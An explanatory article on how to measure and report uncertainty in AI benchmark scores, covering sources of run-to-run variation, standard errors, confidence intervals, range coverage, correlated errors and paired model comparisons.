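# Reporting uncertainty and run counts in AI capability evaluations

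## What a benchmark score is and where its uncertainty comes from

An AI capability evaluation measures what an AI system can do, usually by giving it a fixed set of questions or tasks and counting its successes. The set and its scoring rules make up a benchmark, and each question or task is an item. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and independent organisations publish them to compare models. People use these scores to decide which systems to buy or deploy. A score is nearly always a single percentage. Because it is based on a limited number of items, and often on one attempt at each, a second evaluation of the same system would seldom give the same figure. The score's uncertainty describes how far apart the two figures could be, which depends on whether the second evaluation would use the same items, the same software around the model, or the same testers.

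### From items to a percentage

Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for AI agents that work at a computer's command line, is a typical case. Each item has a written instruction, a container (an isolated computing environment with its own files and set limits on memory and time) and a suite of tests that check the finished work. A language model on its own only produces text, so the evaluator (the team or organisation running the evaluation) adds a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and turns it into an agent. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI among the scaffolds used on this benchmark. The scaffold passes the instruction to the model, extracts a command from the reply, runs it in the container and returns the output to the model. This loop continues until the model stops or the time runs out. Then the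 tests run, and the item scores 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail.

One complete pass through the benchmark is a run. With N items, m attempts at each, and cᵢ successes on item i, the score is

score = (c₁/m + c₂/m + … + c_N/m) / N

Result tables usually label this quantity pass@1, the estimated probability that the system solves an item in one attempt. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports that most researchers set m to 1.

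Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a coding index that averages three benchmarks with equal weight, as described in its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*. One of them, Terminal-Bench 4.1, has 66 tasks with three attempts at each, so its percentage score summarizes 198 passes and failures. If a single task went from three failures to three passes, that score would rise by 1.5 percentage points. The other two benchmarks have 132 and 124 tasks, and one of them gives partial credit, scoring a solution zero if it fails a blocking check and between 70 and 100% otherwise. The final index combines 966 attempts at 322 tasks into one number. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) criticizes the usual table, with one row per system and one score per row, for leaving out the execution history behind each score.

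### The five counts

Up to five counts may lie behind a figure, and each samples a different kind of variation.

| Count | What it counts | Variation it samples |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Questions or tasks in the benchmark | Differences in success rate from one item to another (between-item variance) |
| Runs | Complete passes by the same system | Differences in result when the same system repeats the same item (within-item variance) |
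| Setups | Combinations of scaffold, prompt, settings, provider, time and token limits, and scoring | Differences due to the tester's choices |
| Evaluators or raters | Teams that ran the evaluation, or the people and models that graded single answers | Differences between teams doing the same evaluation, or between gradings of the same answer |
| Models | AI models tested | Differences between models, which matter when a claim concerns AI systems in general or a trend |

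An evaluation that samples a source of variation only once gives no information about how much that source affects the score. In the Artificial Analysis index, each agent's Terminal-Bench percentage is based on 66 items and three runs, but only one setup and one evaluator. More runs with the same setup would not show what the score would have been with another scaffold.

The amounts of variation that come from items and from runs can differ greatly between benchmarks, or parts of one, with the same average score. *New Report* (2026), a summary by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) of its guidance on the statistics of AI evaluation, compares two parts of the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. A set of models averaged roughly 83% on both. On word problems about small tables of data, the models were fairly consistent across repeated runs of the same question, but their success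 varied a good deal from question to question. On problems about whether an argument is logically valid, their success varied less between questions, and they were less consistent on each one.

Grading adds its own variation when a person or a model judges the answers. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools and images, isolates this variation by having an AI judge grade the same recorded attempts three times. For one agent, built on GPT-5.4, the highest and lowest of the three success rates differed by 1.89 percentage points.

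### Why identical runs differ

A language model can return different outputs for the same input, though evaluation software often treats it as deterministic. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* lists four sources of variation: sampling, hardware, the environment and the evaluation procedure.

Sampling is the most direct of them. A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For every possible next token i the model computes a raw score zᵢ, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

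pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, which the tester can usually set. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a toy customer-support agent with four candidate tokens, whose raw scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1, the agent looks up the customer's order with probability 0.637, escalates the case with probability 0.202, asks for clarification with probability 0.142 and denies the request with probability 0.019. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, so more than a third of runs would begin with something other than looking up the order. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the probability of looking up the order to 0.869, and raising it to 2 lowers that probability to 0.453.

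Each token a model samples becomes part of the input for the next, so sampling one different token can change everything after it. In an agent, it may change a command, then that command's output, then the plan. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs on the same coding task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, one agent's scores on a single task ranged from 0 to 0.679, although the testers reset the software to the same state before each run.

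The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. A tester who reuses the seed and controls everything else can therefore repeat a sampled run exactly. Testers more often set the temperature to 0, which makes the software always take the most probable token. This removes the variation caused by sampling, but some variation from other sources remains.

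The remaining variation starts with rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A model computes many long sums, and researchers have disagreed about why the order of addition changes between identical requests. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) points to the scheduling of parallel threads on the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the models. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) rejects that explanation, reporting that a GPU repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data returns results that agree to the last bit. It attributes the change to batching instead. A server processes many users' requests together, the batch size changes with traffic, and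 the low-level routines divide up their sums differently for different batch sizes.

The company's test of this is persuasive. Its researchers sent a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and received 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers substituted routines that add in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The test covers one model and one prompt, but *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) also treats batching as the main source of variation at temperature 0 and notes that serving software has begun to adopt the fix. The fix makes the model run more slowly. In a trial with a smaller model, the same workload took 42 seconds instead of 26. Outside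 evaluators who reach a model through a company's servers usually can't control the batching or choose which routines are used.

Rounding differences are tiny, and they matter only where two tokens nearly tie. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% on one hardware configuration, but "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% on another, and the two answers diverged from there. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) likewise found a negligible effect on token probabilities close to 0 or 1 and a significant one between 0.2 and 0.8. In a long chain of reasoning, near-ties can occur at many points. When Yuan and colleagues varied the GPU type, GPU count and batch size, one small reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points in a 16-bit number format and zero in a 32-bit format.

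An agent's environment can also affect its score. Websites and databases change between runs, and tools time out. *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), by the AI developer Anthropic, reports that as many as 6% of Terminal-Bench tasks failed on the company's computing cluster because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic's engineers also had the impression that pass rates varied with the time of day, though they did not measure this formally. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has recalibrated the time, processing power and memory allowed for tasks, and it has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

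### Four measures of spread

Suppose a system takes a 100-item benchmark five times and scores 60, 62, 63, 64 and 66%, for a mean of 63%. A report could put at least four different numbers after the mean's "±" sign, or draw any of them as an error bar.

The standard deviation measures how far individual values lie from their mean. The five distances are −3, −1, 0, 1 and 3, and their squares add up to 20. Dividing by four (one fewer than the number of runs, because the mean comes from the same data) gives 5, and the square root of 5 is 2.24 points.

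The standard error is the standard deviation the mean would show if someone repeated the five-run study many times. Means vary less than single runs. Here the standard error is 2.24 divided by the square root of five, or 1.00 point.

A confidence interval is a range produced by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repetitions, usually 95%. With five runs, the 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors on either side of the mean, which here gives 60.2% to 65.8%. The multiplier comes from Student's t distribution, which accounts for the uncertainty in estimating the standard deviation from only five runs. The interval does not mean that 95% of runs will score within those limits.

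The range is the distance from the lowest to the highest observed value, which is 6 points.

| Measure | Error bar | Full width (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 63 ± 1.00 | 2.0 |
| Standard deviation | 63 ± 2.24 | 4.5 |
| 95% confidence interval | 63 ± 2.78 | 5.6 |
| Range | 60 to 66 | 6.0 |

The widest bar is three times as wide as the narrowest, even though both show the same data, so an error bar without a label is of little use. With more runs, the standard error and the confidence interval shrink, the standard deviation settles near a fixed value, and the range stays the same or grows.

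### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

All four numbers in this example describe repeated runs on the same 100 items. Whether run-to-run variation is the relevant kind depends on what the score is meant to estimate. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is the system's expected success on the benchmark's fixed items, from generalized accuracy, which is its expected success on the wider population of similar items.

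*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example of why a difference in benchmark accuracy may not indicate a difference in generalized accuracy. Two models answer the same 100 true-or-false questions, and each would give the same answers every time. One gets 50 right and the other 52, so the second model's benchmark accuracy is two points higher, with no uncertainty. But a different 100 questions from the same source would have given a different count, with a standard deviation of about five questions, so a gap of two is poor evidence that the second model has the higher generalized accuracy. NIST makes the same point about real models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, where a pair of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

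Wang thinks benchmark accuracy is enough only when the evaluator cares about those particular questions, as with a driving test whose questions are public or a list of important unsolved problems. NIST lets evaluators choose the measure that fits their purpose and asks them to state their choice. Most readers of a coding score want to know how well the model does on coding tasks in general. For them, the interval of 60.2 to 65.8% in the five-run example is too narrow, because it accounts for variation between runs but not for the choice of items.

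### Random error and bias

Random error varies between repetitions, pushing some scores above the true value and others below it, so averaging reduces it. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of repetitions, so halving it takes four times as many. Bias shifts every repetition in the same direction, so adding repetitions narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value without reducing the bias.

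Memory limits can produce both random and systematic error. In Anthropic's strictest configuration, the system killed a container as soon as it exceeded its memory limit, so a brief spike in memory use could randomly end one attempt and not the next. The error is systematic when the same failure happens in every run. One Terminal-Bench task involves fitting a statistical model, and some AI models start by installing a large collection of data-analysis packages. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. An AI model that always starts this way will score zero even over a hundred runs, though it might solve the task with more memory. An incorrect answer key also causes systematic error, because the right answer is marked wrong every time.

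Whether the memory limit counts as a bias depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. Anthropic considers it equally legitimate to test performance under tight limits and under generous ones. A failure caused by the limit is a correct result if the evaluator is testing whether the model can program with little memory, but it is misleading if the evaluator wants to know whether the model can do the statistics.

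Evaluators disagree about which kind of variation is most important to report. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats benchmark items as a sample from a larger, unseen population and argues that the stated uncertainty should cover the choice of items. Bjarnason and colleagues argue that evaluators should repeat every evaluation, because chance may raise or lower the score from a single run. Others would vary the setup and the evaluators. Anthropic's memory experiments support this position, as does Epoch AI's observation that the choice of agent software affects performance.

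## What a range from a few values can tell

In the five-run example above, scores ranged from 60% to 66%. The number of runs affects how likely such a range is to contain the next run's score or the system's true accuracy, because three runs usually span a narrower range than ten.

### Where the next score will fall

Suppose an evaluator runs a system n times and then once more, changing nothing in between. Each of the n + 1 scores is equally likely to be the highest, so the new one is the highest with probability 1/(n + 1). It is the lowest with the same probability. In every other case it lies inside the range of the earlier scores:

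P(next score inside the range) = 1 − 2/(n + 1) = (n − 1)/(n + 1)

This gives 50% for three runs, 67% for five and 82% for ten. Reaching 95% takes 39 runs. The formula holds for any distribution of scores, provided that ties are rare and the scores are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the scores is equally likely. If the provider updated the model halfway through, the scores would not be exchangeable.

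*HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), a benchmark in which models operate particle-physics software, provides a small check of the formula. Its leaderboard shows one designated run per model, and the testers repeated the suite five times for ten of the models. The designated run's mean score lay inside the range of the five repeats for seven of the ten models, and the formula predicts 6.7. Ten cases are too few to confirm the formula, since a true rate of 50% or 85% could also have produced seven. When the testers counted tasks passed instead, nine of the ten designated runs lay inside the range. A share above 67% is expected here because whole-number counts often tie, and a run that ties with the lowest or highest repeat is treated as inside.

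The 82% for ten runs is an average over many sets of ten. Some sets include extreme scores, so their ranges cover nearly all later runs, while the ranges of other sets cover far fewer. It takes many more values to be confident that a particular range covers at least 95% of later runs. SigmaZone's *nonparametric method*, a documentation page for statistical software, puts that confidence at only 35.8% for 25 values. The standard formula for n values, 1 − n·0.95ⁿ⁻¹ + (n − 1)·0.95ⁿ, gives 8.6% for ten values and reaches 95% confidence only at 93.

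A range is much better at capturing the middle of the distribution. Half of all possible runs fall below the population median, so an independent run has an even chance of landing on either side of it. The range misses the median only if all n runs land on the same side:

P(range contains the median) = 1 − 2·(1/2)ⁿ = 1 − 2¹⁻ⁿ

The range of scores has a 75% chance of containing the system's typical score after three runs, 94% after five and 99.8% after ten. However, about one further run in five or six will fall outside the ten-run range.

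### More runs widen the range

Each additional run could produce an extreme score, so the range tends to grow with the number of runs. For normally distributed values, Minitab's *Unbiasing constants d2(), d3(), and d4()* gives the expected range of N values as d2(N) × σ, where σ is the true standard deviation and d2 is a multiple that statisticians have tabulated. The multiples below come from the SixSigma R package's *Shewhart Constants for Control Charts*, a table for factory quality control, where engineers estimate σ from the ranges of small samples.

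| Values | Next value falls in the range | Range contains the median | Expected range | Standard error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 75% | 1.69σ | 0.58σ |
| 5 | 67% | 94% | 2.33σ | 0.45σ |
| 10 | 82% | 99.8% | 3.08σ | 0.32σ |

Going from three runs to ten widens the expected range by 82% but cuts the standard error by 45%. An evaluator who publishes only the range will therefore look less certain after ten runs than after three, although the mean is more precise.

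Dividing an observed range by d2 gives an estimate of σ. A 5-point range implies a standard deviation of about 3.0 points if it comes from three runs and 1.6 points if it comes from ten, so a reader who doesn't know the count can't estimate σ from the range. Even with the count, the estimate is rough, because the range of three values has a standard deviation of 0.89σ, more than half its expected size.

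### Three runs barely determine a standard deviation

Reporting the standard deviation instead of the range avoids this dependence on the count, but the standard deviation is also an estimate from the runs. The confidence interval for the mean extends t·s/√n on either side, where s is the estimated standard deviation and n is the number of runs. Bronx Community College's *Critical Values of Student's t Distribution* lists the 95% multiplier t as 4.303 for three runs, 2.776 for five and 2.262 for ten. With a very large number of runs, it would be 1.96.

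The standard deviation also has a confidence interval. For n normally distributed values, (n − 1)s²/σ² follows a chi-square distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, where s is the sample standard deviation and σ is the true one. Boost's programming documentation page *chi square std dev test* shows how to use this to calculate confidence limits for σ.

| Values | t multiplier | 95% interval for the mean | 95% interval for the standard deviation |
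|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | mean ± 2.48s | 0.52s to 6.28s |
| 5 | 2.78 | mean ± 1.24s | 0.60s to 2.87s |
| 10 | 2.26 | mean ± 0.72s | 0.69s to 1.83s |

With three runs, the upper confidence limit for the standard deviation is twelve times the lower one. The sample standard deviation also falls below the true value in 63% of three-run samples. A benchmark that appears stable after three runs may have produced three similar results by chance.

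With only a few runs per model, even a large difference in standard deviation can be weak evidence that one model is steadier than another. *LED-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark on engineering drawings, reports standard deviations from three runs for each of eleven models, ranging from 0.31 to 3.03 points. The largest is almost ten times the smallest, but their 95% intervals overlap (1.6 to 19 points for the largest and 0.16 to 1.9 for the smallest). If all eleven models had the same true standard deviation and normally distributed scores, a ratio this large would still appear about 28% of the time.

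### One system, reported from three runs and from ten

Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their agents ten times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems taken from GitHub. One agent, which combined the model Qwen3-32B with the R2E-Gym scaffold, solved 23.9% of the problems on average at a temperature of 0.6. Its scores ranged from 21.4% to 26.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points.

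If another evaluator had stopped after three runs and happened to get the same mean and standard deviation, the two reports would compare as follows.

| Measure | Three runs | Ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 23.9% | 23.9% |
| Standard deviation | 1.4 points | 1.4 points |
| 95% interval for the standard deviation | 0.7 to 8.8 points | 1.0 to 2.6 points |
| Standard error of the mean | 0.81 points | 0.44 points |
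| 95% confidence interval for the mean | 20.4 to 27.4% | 22.9 to 24.9% |
| Width of the range | about 2.4 points (expected) | 5.0 points (observed) |
| Chance that the next run falls in the range | 50% | 82% |

The three-run report would probably have a range about half as wide as the ten-run report's, but its confidence interval for the mean is three and a half times as wide. The range is narrower mostly because the runs stopped early. If only one of the ten runs had the lowest score, 21.4%, and only one had the highest, 26.4%, then just 8 of the 120 possible sets of three runs contain both, and nearly half contain neither.

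Bjarnason and colleagues describe the range as a window in which a single run's result could fall anywhere. That is reasonable if readers don't treat the ends of the window as limits, because an eleventh run would have an 18% chance of falling outside it. Both columns cover only benchmark accuracy.

### When the values share part of their error

The standard error shrinks with √n because independent errors partly cancel. Errors with a common cause cancel less. Suppose that each of n values has an error with variance σ², and that the errors of any two values have the same correlation r. The variance of their sum then consists of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of rσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean:

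Var(mean) = [nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²]/n² = (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)r]

The mean of k independent values would have variance σ²/k. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for k gives the effective number, the number of independent values that would carry as much information:

effective number = n/[1 + (n − 1)r]

Ten values with r = 0.5 have an effective number of 10/5.5, or 1.8, so they are worth less than two independent values. Adding more hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, which is 2 here.

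One cannot detect this from the spread among the values, which shrinks when the correlation r is positive. One can then split each error into a shared part, with variance rσ², and an individual part, with variance (1 − r)σ². Only the individual parts make the values differ. *CMIP3 ensemble spread, model similarity, and climate prediction uncertainty* (Jewson and Hawkins, 2009) derives the correction for a set of climate models with equally correlated predictions. The correction divides the variance among the models by 1 − r, which doubles it at r = 0.5.

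The two effects combine in a standard error. With ten values and r = 0.5, the true variance of the mean is 0.55σ². An evaluator who assumes independence calculates s²/10, which averages 0.05σ². The estimated variance is too small by a factor of 11 and the standard error by a factor of 3.3, so a nominal 95% confidence interval contains the true value about 49% of the time.

The formula (n − 1)/(n + 1) still holds under this kind of correlation, because equally correlated normal values are exchangeable. But it applies only to another value with the same shared error. An eleventh such value would fall inside the range of the first ten 82% of the time, even if the true value were well outside it. The formula for the median no longer holds, because it requires independence.

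Even a weak correlation matters when there are many values. At r = 0.01, 500 answers carry about as much information as 83 independent ones. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for questions that a model tended to get right or wrong together. The study did not detect this pattern in independent draws from one model, but it did when all the questions in a run shared a random seed or a few-shot prompt, which is a prompt with a few worked examples. If an evaluator uses a new seed for each run, the spread between runs includes the error that the seed causes, but it doesn't include the effect of the worked examples if those stay the same in every run.

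### Bias that every value shares

A constant bias is the extreme case of a shared error. If every score is too high by b points, the differences between scores stay the same, so the range, the standard deviation and the standard error don't change, whether b is 1 point or 20.

Repeating runs in the usual way leaves such a bias in place. For *Jais 3* (2026), a family of Arabic-centred models, the developers ran each model three times on every benchmark, changing only the random seed and keeping the prompts, generation settings and judge models the same. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than 1 point between runs. Within the limits of three runs, that is good evidence that the seed has little effect on most of these scores. It has no bearing on whether the prompts suit the models or whether the judges grade correctly, because the prompts and judges stayed the same.

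Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured a bias of this kind in grading. They used one AI model as the judge, taking its answers to multiple-choice questions as the key for grading other models. Scores were systematically too high for models less accurate than the judge, because the judge accepted a wrong answer whenever it had made the same mistake. The inflation was sometimes large for models from the judge's own developer. Grading the same answers again with this key would give the same inflated scores.

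More runs can make a biased result more misleading. If the coding agent's scores, which have a standard deviation of 1.4 points, also had a bias of 2 points, the 95% confidence interval from three runs would be wide enough to contain the unbiased value about 71% of the time. The interval from ten runs would contain it only about 2% of the time.

An agent's scores describe a model in a particular setup, and changing the setup can shift them substantially. Qwen3-32B's ten scores with R2E-Gym ranged from 21.4 to 26.4%, but the same model averaged 16.4% with a simpler scaffold at the same temperature.

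Climate researchers who treat the average of many models as an unbiased forecast must assume that the mean of all possible models equals the true future climate. Jewson and Hawkins call this the "perfect ensemble assumption" in the follow-up paper *Uncertain Climate Forecasts From Multimodel Ensembles*, and say that they make it "perhaps somewhat optimistically". Correcting for correlation widens the interval but does not move its centre, so the assumption is still needed.

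### When the values are different AI models

Some evaluations report a range across models, such as the lowest and highest scores of ten leading systems. Others count agreement among models as evidence that an answer is correct. In both cases, if the models make the same mistakes, they provide less information than the same number of independent models would.

Climate researchers can only guess at the correlation. Jewson and Hawkins tried values of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and thought the true figure might be as high as 0.99. They saw no way to estimate it without comparing forecasts with later observations. The correlation is often easier to measure for AI models, because benchmarks have known answers and many forecasting questions have since resolved. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, where the error was the predicted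 probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). The correlations between pairs of models were 0.74 to 0.82, which gives the three models an effective number of 1.1 to 1.2.

That correlation is appropriate for judging how much averaging the three forecasts improves accuracy, but it is weaker evidence that the models share the same flaws. If an event is hard to predict, any sensible forecaster will give it a middling probability, so their errors will all be in the same direction whatever the outcome. The study also found signs that some outcomes had leaked into the training data.

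Comparing wrong answers on multiple-choice questions avoids this problem. Kim and colleagues did this for 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models both answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with 33% expected from random choice among the wrong options. On the second, the figures were 42% and 13%. Shared mistakes were more common between models from the same developer or with the same architecture. They were also more common between more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for developer and architecture. This suggests that adding another leading model provides less new information than adding a weak one.

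Random choice is an easy baseline to exceed, however, since one wrong option may be more tempting than the others and models may favour certain answer positions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) uses a stricter baseline that preserves each model's pattern of wrong answers. On 46 difficult science questions, it found signs that GPT-4.1 and three Claude models shared confident errors, and there were six questions that all four got wrong. The evidence is tentative because one comparison, with only 12 questions that both models missed, was not statistically significant, and flawed questions could explain some of the agreement.

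Another problem is that testers pick models because they are popular, recent, affordable or available. None of the formulas above automatically applies to values chosen this way, and no correlation coefficient can fix that. O'Reilly's textbook chapter *Distribution-Free Statistical Intervals* stresses that even methods that assume no particular distribution require random sampling from the population of interest.

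A list of chosen models may also contain near-copies. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. Conversely, a single unusual model can create a pattern that the others lack. Across 24 models, Ali found that the largest pattern in the errors, apart from overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters, and that this pattern depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B.

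A claim about only the models tested does not require random sampling. An evaluator who tests all eight models a company is considering has the complete range for those eight, apart from the uncertainty in each score. But that range may not apply to other models. If each new model tends to outscore the last, the ninth is not exchangeable with the first eight, and its chance of scoring above their range is higher than the one in nine the formula gives.

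## The case for treating benchmark items as a sample

A company choosing a coding model will give it new bugs to fix, so a benchmark score matters to that company only as evidence of how the model will handle them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, by Evan Miller of Anthropic, is built on this point. It treats a benchmark's questions as random draws from a larger population and defines a model's skill as its average accuracy across that whole population. The error bar should show how far the benchmark score could be from that average because of which questions happened to be drawn.

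Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a post that accompanied the paper, asks whether one model might beat another only because of a lucky choice of questions. This could have happened in Wang's example, where two models got 50 and 52 of 100 questions right.

### The standard error of a score

Let sᵢ be the score on item i and s̄ the mean over n items. Miller estimates the standard error from the spread of the item scores:

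SE = √[Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² / (n − 1) / n]

If every item scores 0 or 1, this is very nearly

SE = √[s̄(1 − s̄)/n]

The 95% confidence interval is s̄ ± 1.96 SE. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the mean of many independent draws is approximately normally distributed, however the individual values are distributed. A single run that scores 63% on 100 items has a standard error of 4.8 points and an interval of 53.5% to 72.5%.

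### What repeated answers remove

Miller splits each item score into two parts, sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ. The first part, xᵢ, is the average score the model would get on item i over endless attempts, and εᵢ is the luck of one attempt. The variances of the two parts add up. With K attempts at each item, the variance of the benchmark score is

Var(s̄) = [Var(x) + E(σᵢ²)/K] / n

Here Var(x) is the between-item variance and E(σᵢ²) is the within-item variance, averaged over items. Adding items reduces both terms, while adding attempts reduces only the within-item term.

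In Miller's example, success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the population, so the between-item variance is 1/12 and the within-item variance is 1/6.

| Answers per item (K) | Between-item part | Within-item part | Total | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/12 | 1/6 | 1/4 | none |
| 2 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1/12 | 1/24 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| 6 | 1/12 | 1/36 | 1/9 | 5/9 |
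| No limit | 1/12 | 0 | 1/12 | 2/3 |

The limit on real benchmarks depends on how much of their variance is within items and how much is between them. In the earlier example of five runs on 100 items, with a mean of 63%, the runs had a standard deviation of 2.24 points, which implies a within-item variance of about 0.05. A single answer has a total variance of 0.63 × 0.37, or 0.233, which leaves 0.183 between items. Five answers per item therefore give a standard error of √[(0.183 + 0.05/5)/100], or 4.4 points, and an interval of 54.4 to 71.6%. This is three times as wide as the interval of 60.2 to 65.8% that accounted only for variation between runs.

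An evaluator who treated the 500 answers as 500 independent items would get a standard error of 2.2 points, half the correct figure. To avoid this, Miller first averages the answers to each item, then applies the formula to the 100 item means. If a model answers in a single token without reasoning first, the evaluator can instead use the probability of the correct token as the item's score, which removes the within-item variance completely.

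Miller warns against setting the temperature to 0 to reduce variance. On a true-or-false question, a model with a 70% chance of answering correctly at temperature 1 will always be right at temperature 0, and a model with a 40% chance will always be wrong. If success rates at temperature 1 are spread evenly between 0 and 1, half of them become 0 and half become 1. The within-item variance disappears, but the between-item variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The total is the same as for one sampled answer per item at temperature 1, and sampling more answers no longer reduces it. Temperature 0 can also change the expected score, which rises from 67% to 75% if success rates at temperature 1 are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1. Temperature 0 makes sense only if the evaluator wants to measure performance at that temperature.

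### Items that come in groups

DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, asks several questions about each passage. A model that misreads a passage may get all of them wrong, so the questions are not independent draws. Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which social scientists developed for survey data of this kind:

SE(clustered) = √[SE² + (1/n²) Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)]

The sum covers every ordered pair of different items in the same group. If a model tends to do well or badly on whole groups, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. If performance on one item is unrelated to performance on the others in its group, the products cancel and the correction is close to zero.

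Miller applied both formulas to results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points and the ordinary one was 0.44, a ratio of 3.05. DROP's 9,622 questions therefore carry about as much information as 1,030 independent ones, by the effective-number reasoning used earlier for correlated values. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. The correction varies so much that an evaluator has to calculate it for each benchmark.

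### Comparing two models on the same items

An unusually hard set of questions lowers the scores of both models, so much of the luck in the choice of items cancels when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other. If r is the correlation between the two models' item scores, the standard error of the difference is

SE(A − B) = √[SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r·SE_A·SE_B]

Suppose two models score 70% and 75% on the same 500 items. An evaluator who treats their item scores as uncorrelated gets a 95% interval for the difference of −0.5 to 10.5 points, which includes zero. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5, a paired analysis narrows the interval to 1.1 to 8.9 points, and the lead is statistically significant. Anthropic reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models on popular benchmarks, so pairing usually improves precision substantially, and it requires no extra model runs.

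A paired analysis can change the conclusion a reader would draw from counting wins in a results table. In an example Miller gives with invented data, one model beats another by about 3 points on two of three benchmarks and loses by 2.5 on the third, a set of 5,000 mathematics questions. The paired intervals for the two wins include zero, but the interval for the loss runs from 1.2 to 3.8 points, so the only clear result favours the other model.

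The same reasoning gives the number of items needed to detect a difference of δ:

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × V/δ²

V is the variance of the difference between the two models' scores on an item. For a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the squared term is 7.85. Miller considers two models with uniformly distributed scores, a correlation of 0.5 and no within-item variance. He sets V at 1/9 and calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, so he suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000. But V should be 1/12, because the covariance is 1/24 and 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12. About 730 questions would then be enough. His suggestion is therefore somewhat cautious for this case, though within-item variance would raise the number.

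### Small benchmarks

Many recent benchmarks have far fewer than 1,000 items because experts must write or check each one. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) cite MLE-bench, which has 75 data-science competitions, and a mathematics competition with 15 problems. They agree that scores need error bars, but argue that intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT) are usually too narrow for benchmarks this small.

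The normal interval fails most clearly when a model solves no items. The score s̄ is then zero, so s̄(1 − s̄) is also zero, and the interval has no width, which implies complete certainty. The table compares the normal interval with three alternatives for a model that solves zero or two of 20 items.

| Method | 95% interval, 0 of 20 | 95% interval, 2 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0 to 0% | −3.1 to 23.1% |
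| Wilson | 0 to 16.1% | 2.8 to 30.1% |
| Exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) | 0 to 16.8% | 1.2 to 31.7% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.1 to 16.1% | 3.0 to 30.4% |

The normal method calculates the standard error from the observed rate of 10%, which gives 6.7 points. The Wilson interval corrects this by using a separate standard error for each possible true rate, and it includes every rate that is within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the observed 10%. If the true rate were 25%, the standard error would be 9.7 points, and the observed 10% would be 1.5 standard errors below it. The Wilson interval therefore includes 25%, which the normal interval leaves out.

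The exact interval uses binomial probabilities instead of a normal approximation. Its upper limit is the true rate at which a model would have a 2.5% chance of solving two items or fewer, and its lower limit is the true rate at which the model would have a 2.5% chance of solving two or more. This guarantees coverage of at least 95%, but usually makes the interval wider than necessary.

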